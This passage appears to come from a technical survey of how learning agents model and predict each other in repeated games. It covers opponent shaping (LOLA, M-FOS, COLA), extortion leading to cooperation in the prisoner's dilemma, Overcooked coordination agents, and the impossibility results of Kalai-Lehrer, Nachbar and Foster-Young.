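In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator under most conditions outcompeted standard fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were errors, while Reciprocators tolerated two to three times as many errors.

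These results depend on favourable assumptions about what players know. Every type of player in a simulation was on the Reciprocator's list of possibilities from the start. Everyone also knew the payoffs, so Bob never has to find out whether Alice likes what he gives her and cannot make the peanut mistake. The Reciprocator infers only how others weigh people's payoffs, and it compares utility functions, not whole decision procedures (see "Identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma: embedded universal agents").

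### Guessing what a new partner is about to do

Two agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way when they have not worked together before. Researchers study this problem in *Overcooked*, a simulated kitchen in which two players earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an agent that infers a new partner's intentions, choosing from a fixed list of 44, such as putting an onion in a particular pot.

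The researchers trained ten partners with different habits and grouped them by how well they cooked together. For each group, they then trained a specialist policy to work with its partners and a network to predict those partners' intentions. They also trained a general network to predict the intentions of all partners. When the agent meets a new partner, it finds the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's, and uses that group's specialist policy.

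The agent cooked with new partners in seven kitchens. When the players could see everything, it did at least as well in six of them as a single policy trained on all ten partners, and when they could not, it did so in all seven. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew when the researchers trained on more partners.

An "intention" here is the next thing the partner will do with an object, such as picking up a plate. The researchers gave the partners different habits by rewarding them differently for such actions, but the agent never estimates those rewards. The method is therefore closer to a policy-only model than its name suggests. Replacing the 44 intentions with the six basic actions, such as moving left, reduced the average score only slightly.

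*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed list, in this case of cooking tasks. Its agent plans with a language model. For each task, the agent estimates how likely its own controller would be to produce the partner's movements if it were doing that task, which is the same projection as in Self Other-Modeling. The agent identified the partner's task correctly 61–79% of the time, depending on the kitchen.

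A comparison agent inferred its partner's task about as accurately but often failed to act on the inference. In an open kitchen, even when it identified the partner's task correctly, it chose a task that did not complement it 41% of the time. Goel and colleagues reduced this to 20% by making the agent reconsider its plan when the partner did something unexpected. Even so, agents trained by reinforcement learning without a language model usually scored higher.

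*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language model to form its own numerical representation of its partner instead of using a list. This raised the model's average *Overcooked* score by 12.0 points. The gain was 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 as the partner, although the model had trained only with a much smaller partner.

### Learning to infer goals from one's own behaviour

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) extended projection to beliefs as well as goals. Its agent plans ahead with a world model and trains two networks to infer, from its own actions, the goal and belief behind them. It can check the inferences against its actual goal and belief. It also feeds the inferred goal and belief into its policy and compares the resulting actions with the ones it took. It then applies both networks to other agents' actions and uses the results to predict what those agents will do next.

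The agent represents goals as learned lists of numbers, so nobody has to name them in advance. However, the proof that it can identify another agent's goal assumes that the true goal is one of a finite set the agent has already learned. For each goal, the agent predicts a series of actions. It is guaranteed to find the true goal if the mismatch between how it and the other agent would pursue that goal is less than half the distance between its predictions for that goal and those for the most similar alternative. While Tom is walking to the lantern, the agent predicts the same actions whether he wants to use it or break it, so the distance is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

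Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind in 13 battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each agent controls one unit on a team. MetaMind won more often than every competing method in nine of the battles. In a battle of three units against five, it won 80.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a method that pools information from all the agents during training and 46.1% for one whose agents send each other messages.

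The researchers then replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run. After a little further training, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7% over eight battles, compared with 25.9% for the method that pools information. The replacement had learned by the same method and was trying to win the same battle, so the test measured how well a team copes with a newcomer's unfamiliar habits, but not how well it copes with a teammate who wants the team to lose.

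## Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with and without the other's payoffs

If another agent is still learning, predicting it for long requires predicting how its policy will change, as well as knowing its current goal and policy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA, a method that calculates this change from the other player's payoffs, and applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to cooperate in the same game without receiving those payoffs.

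The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with simpler payoffs than in "What it means to model another agent". Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

### How LOLA works

A *naive learner* treats the other player's policy as fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Row's and Column's policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total rewards that the two players can expect, which depend on both policies. A naive Row repeatedly adjusts its policy by

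θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁

The gradient ∇₁*V*₁ lists how fast Row's value *V*₁ rises as each number in θ₁ increases, and δ is the step size.

A LOLA player expects Column to take a step of this kind too, so it tries to maximise its value after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that Column is a naive learner, which means that Column's step follows the gradient of Column's own value:

Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂

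If the step is small, Row's value afterwards is roughly *V*₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂*V*₁, its present value plus the effect of Column's step on Row. Row can influence Δθ₂, because its own policy affects what Column finds worthwhile. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The new term multiplies two quantities. ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much Row would gain from a change in Column's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in Row's policy would redirect Column's learning. To calculate the second, Row needs to know Column's payoffs as well as its current policy, because the payoffs determine which way Column will learn. Researchers call deliberate influence on another agent's learning *opponent shaping*.

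### The shaping term in the prisoner's dilemma

In a single round, the shaping term is zero. Cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 whatever Row does, so Row cannot change which way Column learns. A LOLA player therefore learns to defect, as a naive learner does. In the repeated game, Row can respond to Column's last move.

Suppose Column cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Row cooperates with probability *c* if Column has just cooperated and *d* if Column has just defected. Leaving out the first round and any discounting, the average payoffs per round are

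*V*₁ = 2*q* − [*qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*]

*V*₂ = 2[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*] − *q*

As *q* rises, Column's payoff changes at the rate 2(*c* − *d*) − 1. A naive Column therefore learns to cooperate more if *c* exceeds *d* by more than 0.5. The table shows which way Row adjusts its policy if all three probabilities start at 0.5 and Row assumes a step size η of 0.25 for Column.

| Row's probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Shaping term | LOLA total |
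|---|---|---|---|
| after Column cooperates (*c*) | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| after Column defects (*d*) | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

A naive Row lowers both *c* and *d*, because it treats *q* as fixed and cooperating reduces its payoff. A LOLA Row raises *c* and lowers *d*, which moves it towards copying Column's last move, as tit-for-tat does.

These numbers depend on Column's payoffs. If Row's cooperation lowered Column's payoff by 2 instead of raising it by 2, both shaping terms would change sign, and Row would learn to punish Column's defection by cooperating. A LOLA player that is wrong about Column's payoffs can therefore push Column's learning in the wrong direction.

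### What LOLA achieved and what it had to know

Foerster and colleagues defined each policy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They subtracted 2 from every payoff, so constant mutual cooperation earns each player −1 per round and constant mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA players −1.06. The LOLA players' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers because nobody had programmed the strategy in.

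When Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA players with naive learners, a player earned the following average rewards.

| Player's own method | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better by using LOLA, whichever method the other player uses. A naive learner also benefits when the other player uses LOLA, though less than the LOLA player does.

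In these experiments the LOLA players had access to each other's exact policies. Foerster and colleagues also tested a variant with *opponent modelling*, in which Row estimates Column's policy by finding the parameters that make Column's recent actions most probable, then uses the estimate in place of θ₂ in the LOLA formula. This is a policy-only model, so Row still has to be given Column's rewards and still assumes that Column learns by naive gradient steps of a known size.

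"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) compares naive learners with two kinds of LOLA player in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA players with access to each other's policies took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate the policies. The estimates could not be exact, because many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

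### When both players use LOLA

A LOLA player assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. This mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but can be disastrous in other games. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each swerves or goes straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, they crash and each loses 100. Pairs of naive learners averaged about 0, while pairs of LOLA players averaged −85.96. Each LOLA player went straight to teach the other to swerve, and kept going straight when the other didn't swerve.

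Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found the same problem in a game where two riders on a tandem face opposite ways, so one has to pedal backwards. Each LOLA rider expects the other to give way and pedals harder forwards, which leaves both worse off. The paper's remedy is to reduce the shaping term when it conflicts with an update that anticipates the other player's next step without trying to influence it. Players using this method still learned tit-for-tat.

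Another remedy is for each player to assume that the other uses LOLA. But that player would then be using second-order LOLA, which the other would have to take into account, leading to the same regress as in the nested models of the tiger game. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a second-order player earned −1.17 against a LOLA player, less than the −1.04 it would have earned by using LOLA itself.

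*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) avoids the regress by training two neural networks together, one to produce each player's learning steps. Training adjusts the networks until each player's step correctly accounts for the other's actual step. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players earned nearly the highest possible total payoff, although they did not find tit-for-tat. Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption was also why its players can move away from a stable solution after reaching it, but Willi and colleagues proved that players with correct assumptions about each other can do this too. Their method still requires the other player's payoffs, policy and gradients.

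### Methods that need to know less

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides shaping methods into two families. The first, which includes LOLA, builds the opponent's update into the agent's learning rule. The second learns from experience how the agent's behaviour affects the opponent's learning.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the LOLA family but drops the assumption about gradient steps. It assumes only that the opponent chooses actions by a softmax rule, favouring those with higher expected future reward, as the walkers in the food-truck model do. Row can then make cooperation more valuable to Column by cooperating in return, so Column will choose it more often. Row can estimate Column's action values itself, but it needs Column's rewards to do so.

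Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, uses neither the opponent's rewards nor its learning rule. It treats each complete repeated game as a single move in a longer game. At each move it chooses a policy, plays it against the opponent, and lets the opponent learn from the result. Over many of these longer games, it learns which series of policies earns the most. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, well above the −1 for mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than if it had always defected. M-FOS did have important information in this game, because it could see the opponent's current policy.

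### From extortion to cooperation

M-FOS also learned to use *extortion*, a kind of policy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 0.7 after Column cooperates and always defects after Column defects. If Column always cooperates, Column earns 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 per round and Row earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If Column always defects, both soon earn 0. Column does best by cooperating, even though Row gets most of the benefit.

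In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) showed how extortion can lead to cooperation. Their *learning-aware* agents, which take the other players' learning into account, learned to extort naive learners when trained against them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

The example suggests why. If both players use Row's policy, each cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 but has a 0.7 chance of bringing a cooperative reply worth 2, for an average gain of 1.4 from the reply. Each player therefore gains by cooperating more often than the policy prescribes, and both learn to do so.

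This process requires naive learners. In a group of only learning-aware agents, everyone kept defecting because no agent could observe how a learner responds to rewards and punishments. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to move from defection to extortion, and playing against each other gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation.

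Meulemans and colleagues' account also explains LOLA's success. Each LOLA player models the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current policy. If the players look only a few learning steps ahead, each simulated learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which is trying to extort the player simulating it, and cooperation emerges. If they look many steps ahead, the simulated learners move far from the real opponents' policies, and the players then try to extort each other and earn little.

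### Adapting to an opponent within one game

The methods of 2022 and 2024 still divide the players into naive learners, who update often, and shapers, who watch many of those updates. Weis and colleagues removed this division. Their agents can adapt to an opponent during a game through *in-context learning*, which doesn't change their network's weights. Ordinary training changes the weights between games. The same agent can therefore act as the learner on one timescale and the shaper on the other.

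Each agent is a *sequence model*, a neural network that processes the game round by round and keeps a running summary in 128 numbers. A game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent drawn at random. Each fixed opponent is a set of five probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiments. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to work this out from the moves.

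Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One is *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), a standard method that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the agent expected. A2C treats the opponent as part of the environment.

The other algorithm, *Predictive Policy Improvement* (PPI), takes its inspiration from a theory of agents that predict themselves (see "Identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma: embedded universal agents"). Its sequence model learns to predict the agent's own actions as well as the opponent's moves and the agent's rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds after cooperating and after defecting. It then chooses action *a* after history *h* with probability

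π(*a* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *h*) × exp(β*Q*(*h*, *a*))

Here *p* is the model's prediction of what the agent will do, *Q* is the average reward in the simulations, and β is 0.01. Suppose the model gives cooperation a probability of 0.5, and the average reward is 12 after cooperating and 4 after defecting. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.52. After a batch of games, it retrains the model on all the games collected so far, including those with its slightly improved choices. It repeats this for 30 phases.

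With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, each of which led to mutual defection. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each game whether it faced a learning agent and, if not, gave it the fixed opponent's five probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed opponents. Neither version gave agents much reason to learn to identify an opponent from its moves. The agents that were told their opponents' identities had met the same variety of opponents and still defected, so variety alone was not enough to produce cooperation.

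Weis and colleagues also trained agents in separate stages to see how cooperation arises:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained a PPI agent against fixed opponents only. When it met a particular policy, it identified the policy and moved to the best response within a single game.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, exploiting its readiness to adapt. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round. An A2C extortioner, trained against an A2C agent, earned about 1.25, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.
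3. **Cooperation.** They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and the weight updates then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

The final stage was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, pairs of A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection. PPI pairs did not return to defection, so whether extortion leads to lasting cooperation may depend on the algorithm.

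### Doing without the other's payoffs

Weis and colleagues' agents saw both players' moves and their own rewards, but not the opponent's rewards, and they had no separate representation of the opponent's utility function. In half of their training games, the opponent was fixed and had no utility function, because five random numbers determined its behaviour. An agent that explained every opponent's behaviour by a utility function would have been wrong in those games.

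The learning agents had goals, and extortion works only on an opponent that responds to incentives. A sequence model can learn that such opponents cooperate more when defection goes unrewarded, without representing why. The experiment does not show whether the networks also internally estimated the opponent's payoffs, since cooperation could emerge either way.

All the training used one game with fixed payoffs, so what an agent learned about other learners may hold only for those payoffs. If Row's cooperation were worth only 1.2 to Column instead of 2, the extortion policy from the earlier example would give an always-cooperating Column 1.2 × 0.7 − 1 = −0.16 per round, and Column would do better by defecting. To keep Column cooperating, Row would have to return Column's cooperation more than 83% of the time. A LOLA player that received the new payoffs could calculate at once that Column would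 start learning to defect. A sequence model would first have to see Column's behaviour change. It might then adapt well, but Weis and colleagues did not test it on opponents whose goals had changed.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, DUOS, in several games. DUOS learns an update rule that changes the agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds against DUOS, which cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy from match to match.

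Two copies of DUOS eventually cooperated in 99.8% of rounds. DUOS does not use the opponent's payoffs when it plays, but during training Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both copies' payoffs. The result is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate without the other's payoffs.

Lee and colleagues also tested the prisoner's dilemma rule on two new games without retraining it. It came third of seven methods in Chicken, just behind a naive learner, and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. In Chicken, a rule trained on that game earned 2.11 per round, compared with 1.81 for the transferred rule, in a tournament that left out one of the rival methods. Both players' payoffs changed together in these tests, and the rule received its own new payoffs as input. It would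 be harder for the rule to adapt if only the opponent's payoffs changed, because its input would not reflect the change until the opponent acted on it.

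## Two Bayesian players who must predict each other

Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to cooperate without seeing each other's payoffs. A theorem from economics seems to show that ideal learners can do without this information in any repeated game. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who know their own payoffs and start with a prior over the policies the others might follow. Each player plays a best response to its prior, watches the others' moves and updates by Bayes' rule.

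The main condition is that each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Each player's predictions then become accurate, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The players do not have to infer each other's payoffs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, remark that knowing the others' payoffs would not help such a player, because it does not assume that the others play optimally.

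### Why the predictions converge

The prediction half of the result generalises a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Row is playing Column. Let μ be the true probability distribution over complete, endless games between them, and ν the distribution Row expects. The theorem assumes *absolute continuity*: any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ν. A grain of truth guarantees this. Then, with probability 1, as the history *h*ₜ gets longer,

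sup |μ(*A* | *h*ₜ) − ν(*A* | *h*ₜ)| → 0

The supremum is over every event *A* in the rest of the game, from "Column defects next round" to "neither player ever defects again". The largest gap between Row's forecasts and the true probabilities of these events shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose Row gives Column's actual policy a prior probability of 0.01, and that policy never randomises. The product of the probabilities Row gives to Column's actual moves can then never fall below 0.01. Row can therefore give the actual move a probability of one half or less in at most six rounds, because a seventh would take the product below 0.01. This is true whatever other policies are in the prior.

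If Column does randomise, Row learns the probabilities and still cannot foresee each move. Against a fair coin, a forecast of 0.5 is perfect.

Once both players' forecasts are nearly right, each plays a best response to something close to the other's real behaviour. For any small ε, play eventually looks like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

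### Predictions about what never happens

The theorem covers only the path of play, the sequence of moves the players actually make, and not what a player would have done if the other had acted differently.

Every Saturday, Nora sells bread at a market where Omar sells coffee. She could sell coffee too, but she never tries because she believes he would respond by giving his away until she stopped. Each week she correctly predicts that Omar will charge his usual price. If he would in fact have shared the market peacefully, she will never learn this from what she sees.

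This is an example of a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as one in which players correctly predict what others do along the path of play but may be wrong about how others would respond to a deviation. Nora's case counts as a success under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Nachbar explains in a 1996 working paper that the proof replaces each player's real policy, at points the game never reaches, with whatever the other player believes it to be. In the resulting equilibrium, Omar really would give his coffee away, but what happens each Saturday is unchanged.

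Knowing Omar's payoffs could help Nora predict what he will do. Suppose he earns 10 a week alone, would earn 4 if they shared the market, and would lose 2 in a week of free coffee. If he is rational and thinks she is there to stay, he will share, because a price war would leave him 6 a week worse off without driving her out. But if he thinks one bad week would drive her out, a price war makes sense, because it costs him 6 once and earns him an extra 6 in every later week. So to predict him, Nora needs to know what he believes about her as well as his payoffs. Dekel and colleagues point out that real players usually know something about their opponents' payoffs, and develop a stricter kind of equilibrium in which players use that knowledge to form beliefs about moves they never see.

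A change in what the other player wants causes a similar problem. If Omar stops caring about money in week 50, his policy is "compete until week 50, then relax". Nora's prior has a grain of truth only if it gave that whole policy positive probability from the start.

### Priors that contain each other's best responses

If Column's policy is on some list, even an infinite one, Row can easily have a grain of truth by giving every policy on the list some probability. This is harder when Column is also a Bayesian. Each player then plays a best response to its own prior, so each player's list must include the other's best response. A class of policies has the *grain of truth property* if players whose priors give every policy in the class some probability also have best responses in the class. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

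A single Nash equilibrium, with one policy for each player, qualifies trivially but leaves the players nothing to learn. Wyeth and colleagues reproduce a better example from Kalai and Lehrer, set in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some round *t* or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class includes *grim trigger*, which never defects first.

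Suppose the payoffs are those in "What it means to model another agent": each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A reward one round later counts for 0.9 as much. Row thinks that Column will either defect first in round 10 or never defect first. Row has three sensible plans, valued here from round 9 onwards.

| Row's plan | If Column defects in round 10 | If Column never defects first |
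|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect from round 10 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Cooperate until Column defects | 11.1 | 30 |

Row should keep cooperating if it thinks the probability that Column never defects first is above about 0.15. Otherwise it should defect in round 9, one round before Column would. Both plans are in the class. The best response to any prior over the class is also in the class, because every policy in it defects forever after one defection, and the best response is then to do the same.

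However, the class is very narrow. If Column defected once by accident and then went back to cooperating, Row would see behaviour it had considered impossible, and Bayes' rule would not determine Row's new beliefs.

### When the best response falls outside the class

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) uses this game to show how a class of policies can fail to contain its own best responses. The class has three policies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round.

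Suppose each player gives the three policies equal probability, and both open with heads. Row now gives "always heads" a probability of 2/3 and the coin 1/3, so it plays heads again. Column reasons the same way about Row and plays tails. Row has now seen one head and one tail, which only the coin could have produced. Row therefore considers every move equally good and may keep playing heads. If it does, Column keeps playing tails and wins every round, and even after a hundred tails in a row Row is still certain that Column is flipping a fair coin.

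Row's prediction fails because Column's actual policy, to play the opposite of Row's first move forever, is not one of the three policies in the class. Suppose the players add it, together with "copy the other's first move forever". Row's best response now depends on Column's second move as well. If both open with heads and Column then plays tails, Row should suspect that Column is playing the opposite of Row's first move, and should switch to tails. But a policy that depends on the other player's second move is not in the enlarged class either. Nachbar argues that adding more complicated policies only makes the best response more complicated still.

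The players could instead allow for every possible policy. The class would then contain all the best responses, but no prior would let a player learn to predict every policy in it. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

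### Nachbar's conflict between predicting and optimising

Nachbar proved that the problem is general. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives the clearer version, which concerns the policies that each player considers possible. These policies are *learnable* if a player's forecasts become accurate whenever the other player uses one of them. They are *consistent* if each player has a best response, or one arbitrarily close to best, among the policies the other considers possible. They are *diverse* if they include all trivial variants. For example, if Column thinks Row might choose by some rule, Row must allow that Column might use the same rule with heads and tails swapped. If a player allows for a policy that randomises, it must also allow for a similar one that doesn't.

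No priors satisfy all three conditions in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors or many coordination games, however much the players care about the future. If the players care little about the future, no priors satisfy the conditions in any game where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. This second result does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because an impatient player can defect every round whatever it believes.

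For the proof, suppose Row uses a policy *s* that doesn't randomise, and Column considers *s* possible. Diversity then requires Row to consider possible an "evil twin" of *s*, a Column who does the same calculation as *s* and plays the opposite side. *s* loses every round against this twin. Because Row's prior is learnable, Row would eventually predict the losses, and would then do better by switching. So *s* cannot be a best response to Row's prior. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised policy is a best response only if the pure policies it mixes are best responses too.

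The Bayesian version of fictitious play, in which each player treats the other's policy as fixed, fails in this way. The priors are learnable and diverse but not consistent, because neither player's best response is to keep its probability of heads fixed. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent.

An open-minded prior alone cannot guarantee that predictions succeed, although the theorem does not rule out success. For players to predict each other while optimising, something must have coordinated their priors before the game begins.

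Knowing the payoffs could help the players predict each other. Suppose two cyclists meet on a path every day, and each gains 1 if they take different lanes and loses 1 if they take the same one. The evil twin of any policy here always picks the same lane as that policy, so the cyclists collide forever. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that this twin harms itself as much as the other player. He shows that players only need to be able to learn the paths that optimising players would produce for play to approach equilibrium. This weaker requirement is compatible with best responses and diversity in many coordination games. The requirements still conflict in matching pennies, because the twin gains when its opponent loses.

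A cyclist who knows that the other cyclist also hates collisions has a reason to leave the twin out of her prior, which she would lack if she didn't know what the other wanted. Nachbar's diversity condition doesn't depend on payoffs, and he concedes that a compelling theory of how players form beliefs would take them into account. So even a player that predicts only behaviour may need to consider utilities when choosing its prior.

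### When the players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result about players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. It doesn't depend on diversity or any other restriction on the players' priors. Their example is matching pennies with prizes, played here by Ana, who wants the coins to match, and Ben, who wants them to differ.

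| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana plays heads** | Ben buys Ana an ice cream | Ana buys Ben a cola |
| **Ana plays tails** | Ana buys Ben crisps | Ben buys Ana a milkshake |

Each player knows how much they like the prizes, but not how much the other does. But Ana's equilibrium policy depends on Ben's tastes, because she has to mix heads and tails so that he is indifferent between his two moves. Suppose Ben values crisps at 1, loses 1 whenever he has to buy something, and values cola at *x*. Ana should then play heads with probability 2/(*x* + 3), which is 0.5 if he values cola at 1 and about 0.48 if he values it at 1.2.

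Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, most recently playing heads. For now, assume that both players care only about the next round.

1. Ana expects tails from Ben. To match him, she will certainly play tails.
2. If Ben predicts well, he expects her to play tails, so he will certainly play heads. Ana's prediction was wrong.
3. If Ana foresees this, she will switch to heads. Ben, if he foresees that, will switch back to tails, and so on. There are only four pairs of certain moves, and in each pair either Ana or Ben would want to switch.
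4. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected utility.
5. Suppose Ben is randomising because he thinks Ana will play heads with probability 0.48. He is indifferent only if cola is worth exactly 7/6 to him. If it is worth 1.2, heads is worth 0.04 and tails 0.056, so he will certainly play tails.
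6. Ten rounds can go in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million. Ben's way of learning gives one forecast for each, so only about a million exact values of cola could make him indifferent in round 11. If his taste is a random draw from a continuous range, the probability that it equals one of them is zero. The same is true in every later round, and for Ana.

So in almost every round, at least one of them predicts badly. A level-1 player in the tiger game avoids this loop by assuming that the other player is not modelling it, but that assumption is false when the two are equals (see "The two-player tiger game: planning with nested models of the other player").

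Step 6 relies on the players' tastes being independent. Ben can't infer anything about Ana's tastes from his own liking for cola, and she can't see that he likes it, so his forecast of her next move depends only on the moves so far. If his forecasts also varied with his tastes, a million histories could produce far more than a million forecasts.

### Players who plan ahead

The proof is harder for players who care about the future, because they could in principle settle into a predictable pattern and punish anyone who breaks it. Foster and Young rule this out in three stages.

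Either player can get an expected payoff of roughly zero by flipping a fair coin every round, and one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. If both predict well, each must therefore expect close to zero from the rest of the game. Suppose Ana were almost certain to play heads next. Ben would predict it, play tails and gain about 1, and could then flip coins for the rest of the game, which would give him clearly more than zero in total. So if both players predict well, both must randomise, and keep doing so for many rounds.

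A player who randomises for, say, fifty rounds must be indifferent between playing heads fifty times and playing tails fifty times, each followed by the best available continuation. If the stretch is long enough, the run of heads becomes more attractive relative to the run of tails as the player's valuation of the prizes for heads rises. At most one valuation makes the two runs equally good, and a randomly drawn valuation has zero probability of equalling it.

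### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, apart from the small changes described next. In every equilibrium of the unchanged game, both players give every action some probability. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't qualify.
- Before the first round, independent draws from a continuous distribution change every payoff by a small amount. The payoffs then stay fixed. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
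- Given its forecasts, each player maximises its expected discounted payoff exactly. The players may be as patient as they like, provided that they count later rewards for less.
- The players learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

For almost every draw of the payoffs, the probability is then 1 that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. The standard for learning is lenient, since a player counts as having learned if its average squared error goes to zero over time, even if it still makes occasional bad forecasts.

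If the prizes were all one dollar and both players valued money equally, they would know each other's payoffs. Each could then work out the equilibrium and correctly predict that the other would choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Even slight uncertainty about payoffs removes this solution. For other finite games, Foster and Young show that prediction fails with positive probability if the random changes to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, which occasionally produces very large changes.

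The theorem also applies to intentional models, because it covers any way of learning from actions. Suppose Ana knows how tastes vary in the population, works out what each possible Ben would do, and updates correctly after every move. She may correctly conclude that half of the Bens who fit the evidence would play heads next. But the real Ben will either certainly play heads or certainly play tails. Her forecast of 0.5 is therefore wrong for him, and for nearly every other Ben who fits the evidence, even though it is accurate for the group as a whole.

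The argument assumes exact maximisation, so it does not apply to agents whose choices are slightly noisy. When Ben values cola at 1.2 and expects heads with probability 0.48, he gains only 0.016 by choosing tails over heads. If he chose by the softmax rule from the food-truck model with β = 1, he would play tails 50.4% of the time, and Ana's forecast of 0.5 would be almost perfect. Nachbar's theorem also holds for approximate best responses that are close enough to optimal, but it requires diverse priors.

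An outside observer may find the players easier to predict than they find each other. If both use fictitious play, for example, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails converge to the equilibrium probabilities. The observer could then predict well how many heads Ben will play in a year, even while Ana keeps misjudging his next move.

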